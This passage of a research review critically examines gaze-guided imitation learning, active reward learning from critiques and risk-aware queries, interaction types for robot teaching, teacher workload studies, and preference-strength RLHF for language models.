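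Another problem is how the weight $\alpha$ was chosen. The researchers tried seven values for behavioural cloning and nine for the other learners, but neither the main text nor the appendix describes separate validation data for choosing among them. If they chose the value with the best final scores, CGL had more chances to do well than plain behavioural cloning, which had only one. The comparisons with dropout and motion are fairer, since dropout and motion also had nine settings each.

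### Ignoring a misleading clue

A cloned policy can learn to base its actions on the wrong cues, a problem known as *causal confusion*. Players often repeat their last move, so if the screen displays that move, a network can predict the next one fairly well by copying it. When the network plays the game itself, it may then keep repeating its own last move instead of reacting to what happens in the game.

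Saran and Short set this trap by printing the previous action on the screen. Scores fell by an average of 48 per cent for behavioural cloning and 34 per cent with CGL. More than half of the gap between those two falls comes from Enduro, where the CGL agent's score rose from 4 points to 8. With the trap in place, CGL scored 571 per cent higher than plain cloning, or 100 per cent higher without the game Hero. So gaze seemed to help the agents ignore the printed action, though less than one would think from the 571 per cent figure.

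### Faces and voices

The group also studied two other signals that people give without being asked. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay. A network learned to predict rewards from their faces and head movements. In live tests, the taxi did better than a random policy with nine of ten new observers. Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, analysed the speech of 18 people teaching a robot. People talked for 76 per cent of a demonstration when asked to narrate and 37 per cent when told only that the robot could hear them. Speech helped a classifier detect mistakes, but mainly through emotion labels added by hand, and the classifier did much worse with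 only pitch, loudness and timing.

### Independent tests in games

Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020), in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, asked whether an agent should use gaze all the time. They added a gate that learns when to let the predicted gaze map through. In Breakout, it opened as the ball came down towards the paddle and closed once the ball had bounced away. The gate used gaze in 7 to 37 per cent of frames across six games.

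The selective agent scored significantly higher than AGIL in five games and about the same in Breakout. It also beat an otherwise identical agent with a random gate in all six, which is good evidence that timing matters. The gains over behavioural cloning are harder to trust because that baseline was weak. The baseline scored 528 in Centipede, where Saran and Short's plain cloning agent had reached 7,705 with 300 minutes of data from the same collection.

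Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) reported a much less favourable result for CGL in *GABRIL*. They had found that behavioural cloning performed poorly on Atari-HEAD, possibly because its players were not very good, so they recorded 1,160 minutes of new play in 15 games. They trained eight networks for each method and game, and repeated the test with the previous action shown on the screen.

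| Method | Average gain over behavioural cloning | With the previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL also compares the network's activation with a gaze map, but it penalises the squared difference in every cell, including those the player did not look at. Its maps include where the player looked shortly before and after each frame, since people remember what they have just seen and often look ahead to what they will need next.

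This isn't an exact replication, because the data and players differ from the original ones. But the fall from 95 per cent to 1.4 per cent is hard to explain by the choice of games alone. Saran and Short averaged 30 episodes of one learned policy, so luck in training could affect their result more than it would with eight separate networks. The better results for GABRIL and dropout suggest that gaze can help in these games, but that CGL is not a reliable way to use it.

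### Gaze on real robots

A similar loss has worked better on real robots. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,000 demonstrations by 20 people who controlled a robot while watching its camera feed on an eye-tracking screen. They trained a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their gaze loss has the same form as CGL but acts on the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image.

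Over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent. The effect depended heavily on the weight given to the gaze loss. On six of the tasks, the model succeeded 59.5 per cent of the time without gaze, 73.5 per cent with a very small weight and 38 per cent with a large one. The main result includes those six tasks, which could inflate it, but the other 12 still improved by an average of 8.8 percentage points.

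The researchers also tried other targets for the model's attention on the same six tasks. Using maps from an existing program that estimates which parts of an image draw the eye raised the success rate to 67.2 per cent, a gain more than half as large as the one from real gaze. Directing attention to the centre of the image or spreading it evenly made the model worse than having no target. Much of the benefit may therefore be available without an eye tracker, but the target has to be roughly where a person would look.

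Where people look also depends on how they teach, as Saran's comparison of the two kinds of demonstration suggested. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) had 16 people pick up and place cutlery with their bare hands or with various teaching devices. When people moved one robot arm to control another, their gaze shifted from the objects towards the gripper. Asking them to look at the objects partly corrected this.

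Ishida and colleagues then trained policies for a real robot with gaze from each source. With unfamiliar objects in view, the robot picked up the fork in 18.8 per cent of trials without gaze data, in 68.8 per cent with gaze from people using their bare hands, and in none with gaze from people controlling the second arm. Each figure comes from only 16 trials, but the differences are very large.

The people in the GazeAct study also controlled a robot remotely, yet their gaze helped. One likely reason is the difference in training methods. Ishida's team blended distracting patterns into the image away from the predicted gaze, so if the prediction landed on the gripper, the patterns could obscure the object the robot needed to see. A small attention loss instead leaves the whole image available, and the model can still learn from the recorded actions when the gaze is unhelpful.

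In these experiments, the robot needs the person's gaze only during training. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a policy that also uses live gaze while the robot works. The person has to keep using an eye tracker, but they can show the robot which object they want now, something gaze recorded during training can't show.

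## Learners that ask: tests with simulated teachers and a survey of interaction types

An instruction or a glance helps only if it relates to what the robot is unsure about. In an *active query*, the learner chooses a question whose answer it expects to be informative. In the ladle example, a robot that considers two candidate rewards equally likely could wait until someone moves the plate, put the ladle to the right of the bowl, and ask whether that was correct.

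### Asking for critiques

*Active Reward learning from Critiques* (ARC), the method of Cui and Niekum, shows the teacher a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of the robot's moves, and asks which stretches are good and which are bad. The design suits the remote call centre described earlier, where an operator can't guide the arm and may not know the robot's controls. It also spares people from having to name the best action in a single state taken out of context. ARC repeats five steps:

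1. It samples reward functions from its current belief, using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.
2. It works out the best policy for each sampled reward and follows it to produce a candidate trajectory. Each candidate therefore pursues one consistent aim, which makes it easier for a person to judge.
3. For every move in a candidate, it predicts how the teacher would label the move and how far each label would shift its belief.
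4. It shows the teacher the candidate with the highest expected information gain.
5. The teacher marks the good and bad stretches, and ARC updates its belief on every move in them.

For a single move $a$ in state $s$, the expected information gain is

$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(b_{\text{good}}\,\|\,b) + P(\text{bad})\,D(b_{\text{bad}}\,\|\,b)$$

Here $b$ is the current belief, $b_{\text{good}}$ and $b_{\text{bad}}$ are the beliefs after each label, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in Saran's gaze loss. Weighting by probability limits the influence of unlikely labels. If ARC assigns a 99 per cent probability to a move being good, the label "bad" would change its belief a lot, but that change gets a weight of only 0.01. To score a whole trajectory, ARC assumes that the earlier moves received their most probable labels. Because these assumptions accumulate, it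 multiplies the gain by 0.9 for each further move.

A "good" label is treated like a demonstration of that action. For a "bad" label, the likelihood is one minus the probability that a person who wanted the reward would choose the action. In the earlier two-action example, labelling going left "bad" moves the belief from 50/50 to 12/88, while a demonstration of going left moves it to 88/12. If two actions are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of at most 0.5 of being labelled good, although a careful teacher would label both good.

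### The tests of ARC

All the teachers in these tests were programs with access to the true reward. Cui and Niekum generated 100 random 8×8 gridworlds for each of four levels of complexity, with 8 to 48 features determining the reward. They compared ARC with random trajectories and with *active sampling*, a 2009 method by Manuel Lopes and colleagues that requests demonstrations in the states where the learner has the least certain predictions of what the expert would do. In each round, ARC showed one trajectory of up to eight moves, while active sampling requested eight demonstrations.

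After four rounds, active sampling had the lowest policy loss, and ARC was about halfway between it and random trajectories. After 12 rounds, ARC had nearly caught up, and it was ahead in the worlds with fewer features. Cui and Niekum had expected ARC to start slowly, because a demonstration identifies a best action, while a "bad" label only rules one out. ARC's predictions are also poor until its belief is roughly right.

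In the 48-feature worlds, ARC did better than both rivals per unit of the teacher's effort, but this result depends on how one counts effort. Cui and Niekum counted one segment mark as one demonstration, and a trajectory of eight moves needed only about two marks. But a person has to judge all eight moves to know where the marks belong. If judging a move took a quarter of the effort of a demonstration, the total effort of a critique would double from two units to four. On the other hand, spotting a bad move may be much easier than working out the best one. The experiment had no human teachers, so it can't show which effect is larger.

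The other task was to place an object on a table near two other objects, with four true rewards and 100 runs for each. After five rounds, ARC had a lower policy loss than both competing methods. One of the four rewards made several actions equally good, and active sampling could not collect all of them. ARC also handles ties awkwardly, but this evidently did not stop it from doing well on average.

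Cui and Niekum also corrupted up to 40 per cent of the labels. At that level, ARC did better when $\alpha$, its confidence in the teacher, was below 100. The errors were random, so the test did not cover consistent misunderstandings, which the Bayesian model handles badly. The paper does not include the user study that the researchers planned.

### Asking where a mistake would cost most

A learner can be very uncertain about something that hardly matters, so the method in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) asks about the states where the current policy might do worst. For each state, it computes the policy loss under every sampled reward and takes a high percentile of those losses, usually the 95th, as the *value at risk*.

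Suppose the learner has 100 sampled rewards. In state A, its chosen action loses nothing under 94 of them and 10 points under the other six. In state B, it loses nothing under 50 and 1 point under the other 50. The learner is more uncertain about the right action in B, but it asks about A because the value at risk is 10 in A and 1 in B.

In 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features, this rule reduced policy loss faster than active sampling did when both asked for single actions. With critiques, it did slightly worse than ARC for the same number of queries, but took 0.01 seconds to choose each query, while ARC took 866 seconds. The paper calls this a difference of three orders of magnitude, although its timings give a ratio of about 86,000. ARC is slow because it re-estimates its belief twice for every move of every candidate trajectory.

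The lead over random critiques was small in these worlds, where nearly every state was informative. In a world with barriers, random queries needed about 3.5 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

The researchers also had a robot learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot considered 50 possible rearrangements, each with one object moved, and asked for a demonstration in the riskiest one. Across 100 simulated trials, it made smaller placement errors than when it asked for demonstrations in random rearrangements.

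The robot can also stop asking and act when the value at risk is below 5 per cent of the best achievable value. In the table tests, the estimated bound stayed above the actual worst error. But the bound is only as reliable as the model of the teacher, and in those tests the teacher was a program whose demonstrations came from the kind of reward the learner assumed.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in the earlier rule. A state can look risky because of a choice the robot makes several steps later, and asking at that later point would be more useful. Under their own rule, the robot seeks information about whether each action is better than the one it would take, and by how much. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a policy that is nearly optimal with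 high probability, which they describe as the first such guarantee for imperfect teachers. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and assumes that the learner knows how error-prone the teacher is.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the risk-aware rule beyond small grids. It combines the rule with a faster way of estimating uncertainty and applies it to Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation with continuous positions and speeds. Both the risk-aware rule and an information-gain rule did substantially better there than random queries, the only baseline tested in that environment.

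### Four ways to teach

A learner needs to choose a good question, but it can also choose what kind of answer to ask for. The 2021 survey by Cui and colleagues sorts these kinds of answer into four types, which Koppol had identified in an earlier paper. The survey's running example is a robot that restocks warehouse shelves.

| Type | What the learner presents | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
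| Showing | A situation, such as an item to shelve | Demonstrates what to do |
| Categorizing | One behaviour | Chooses a label from a fixed set, such as good or bad |
| Sorting | Several behaviours | Ranks them or picks the best |
| Evaluating | One behaviour | Corrects it or marks parts of it |

ARC belongs to the evaluating type. If the teacher instead gave the same trajectory a single good-or-bad rating, the interaction would be categorizing, and the learner would have to infer which moves the teacher disliked.

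The survey arranges the literature as a graph with two paths from interaction type to training data. One is direct, because the interaction type determines the form of the answer and how the learner should interpret it. The other goes through the teacher's performance. If the robot asks someone to choose between two equally bad ways of gripping a box, the person may struggle to decide and has no way to explain how to grip it properly. Fatigue and confusion can also lead to fewer or noisier answers. The training data then affect how well the robot performs.

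### How much an answer is worth

To compare types along the direct path, the survey uses information gain. Write $H(R)$ for the *entropy* of the learner's belief about the reward, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For interaction type $i$ in state $s$, the best available query $q$ has the gain

$$\Phi_i(s) = \max_{q}\left(H(R) - E_{c}\left[H(R \mid c)\right]\right)$$

where $c$ is the teacher's answer and the expectation runs over the possible answers.

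Take four equally likely reward functions, which give an entropy of 2 bits:

- A reliable yes/no answer that splits them evenly leaves two candidates and gains 1 bit.
- A reliable four-way answer that identifies the right one gains 2 bits.
- A yes/no answer that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The remaining entropy is 1.72 bits, so the gain is only 0.28.

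It would take at least four of these unreliable answers to supply, on average, as much information as one reliable yes or no. A four-way answer that is right 80 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly, still provides 0.96 bits. But a person who gets 80 per cent of yes/no questions right may be less accurate with four options, and may need more time. Ranking the interaction types with this formula would require measuring how accurately people answer each one and how much effort it takes.

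### The missing link in 2021

Researchers had already shown that interaction types differ in mental workload and ease of use. But according to the survey, "no existing work has directly studied" how those differences affect what the learner finally learns. The survey does not describe a systematic search, so this claim is a judgement about the field.

They also called for a common measure of the burden of teaching. Most studies had used session length or people's own ratings of their workload, but time misses part of the burden and ratings vary greatly between people. Many algorithms also used the same model of a nearly rational teacher for every interaction type, although people who know a robot is learning from them may exaggerate a movement to make a point.

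Even a very informative question can confuse the person who has to answer it, and information gain does not account for this. Habibian and colleagues (2022) note in *Here's What I've Learned* that onlookers may find such questions arbitrary and misleading.

### Letting the learner choose the type

Four of the survey's authors helped build *INQUIRE*, a system that applies the survey's formula. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues presented it at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning. Before each question, it compares the best available demonstration, correction, preference and good-or-bad query. In three of four simulated domains, it usually began with a demonstration and then asked for preferences. Averaged over all the domains, it learned better than systems limited to one type of query and better than a fixed plan of three demonstrations followed by preferences. Its lead was clearest when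 every question had to start from the same state, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first.

INQUIRE can also account for the cost of each type of query. The researchers assigned 20 units to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a good-or-bad rating, and the system asked for more ratings, which had the lowest cost. These costs were examples, not measurements from people. The formula divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so although a demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, its gain is divided by a number only 1.9 times as large. The choice of unit also matters, because multiplying all the costs by ten would reduce that ratio to about 1.4.

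The simulated teacher always gave its best answer. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, recruited 11 people to teach related learners that also chose among the four interaction types. Each person taught a simulated lander and a program that arranges pizza toppings, with ten questions per session. The learners did well with the pizza but less well with the lander, and one got worse at landing as the lesson went on.

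Human error may not be the main reason, because simulated teachers had similar trouble with the same stored set of 2,200 landings. Callaghan used a stored set because generating new landings took minutes. The study didn't measure workload or compare a free choice of interaction types with a single type. In his pizza simulations, asking only for demonstrations led to a higher final reward than choosing among types in six of nine pairings of teacher and learner, and tied in two. So INQUIRE's advantage doesn't carry over to every learner and task, at least when demonstrations take no extra effort.

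### Workload and learning in real teaching

Cui returned to the question of workload in *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), which compared demonstrations given by guiding a robot's arm by hand with those given by remote control, using a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse, a joystick-like device. Twelve students tried all three methods and filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. They needed less practice to guide the arm (p = 0.038) and found it more intuitive, but preferred remote control for collecting large amounts of data because guiding the arm was physically tiring.

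The researchers also trained policies on 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks. Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did worse for pressing a sanitizer pump, which requires force. Combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with virtual-reality ones improved results by an average of 20 per cent over a single method.

This study measures both the teacher's experience and the robot's performance, which the survey found had not been linked, but it uses different people for each. One practised demonstrator supplied all the training data, so the results can't show whether a tired or frustrated teacher produces a worse robot. All three methods are also forms of demonstration, so the study doesn't compare different types of interaction. Hirota's small kitchen studies, described earlier, come closer to doing that, because the researchers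 measured both teaching time and results for verbal corrections and for choices between two movements.

The wider field has been slow to follow. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers and concluded that applications often disregard human factors. They propose seven measures of feedback quality, covering the person, the interface and the model. They also note that language model training relies mostly on pairwise comparisons, a narrow form of sorting.

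### Questions for language models

Niekum's current group has extended pairwise comparison by asking how strong a preference is. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, start with two ordinary judgements, that answer A is better than B and that C is better than D. A further label records which preference is stronger. If it is the first, the reward $r$ should satisfy

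$$r(A)-r(B) > r(C)-r(D)$$

Training uses the current gap between C and D as the minimum gap for A and B. That minimum stays fixed while training adjusts the model, because otherwise the model could satisfy the inequality by reversing the weaker preference.

The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3b, with this method and compared its answers with those of the same model trained on ordinary preferences. A separate reward model rated the new method's answers higher 62.4 per cent of the time. Training with the numerical strength scores supplied with the data reached 61.3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the new labels for a smaller data set, the gap was clearer, at 62.2 against 56.9 per cent.

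When the researchers paired the preferences so that weak ones were represented as much as strong ones, accuracy at predicting the better answer rose from 71 to 80 per cent, but the win rate fell to 57.8 per cent. The model seems to have learned many slight distinctions and missed a few important ones.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that people find it easier to compare two preferences than to give a score. No people supplied labels in these experiments, so this claim remains untested. A person might have to read four answers to give one yes-or-no judgement, and the 2021 survey recommended that researchers measure this kind of effort. The method also chooses which preferences to pair by sampling rather than by looking for the most informative question.

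In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, other researchers (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) have a language model question its user directly to work out what that person prefers. The user can answer in ordinary words, without watching a robot or marking a trajectory, but still has to spend time on each question.
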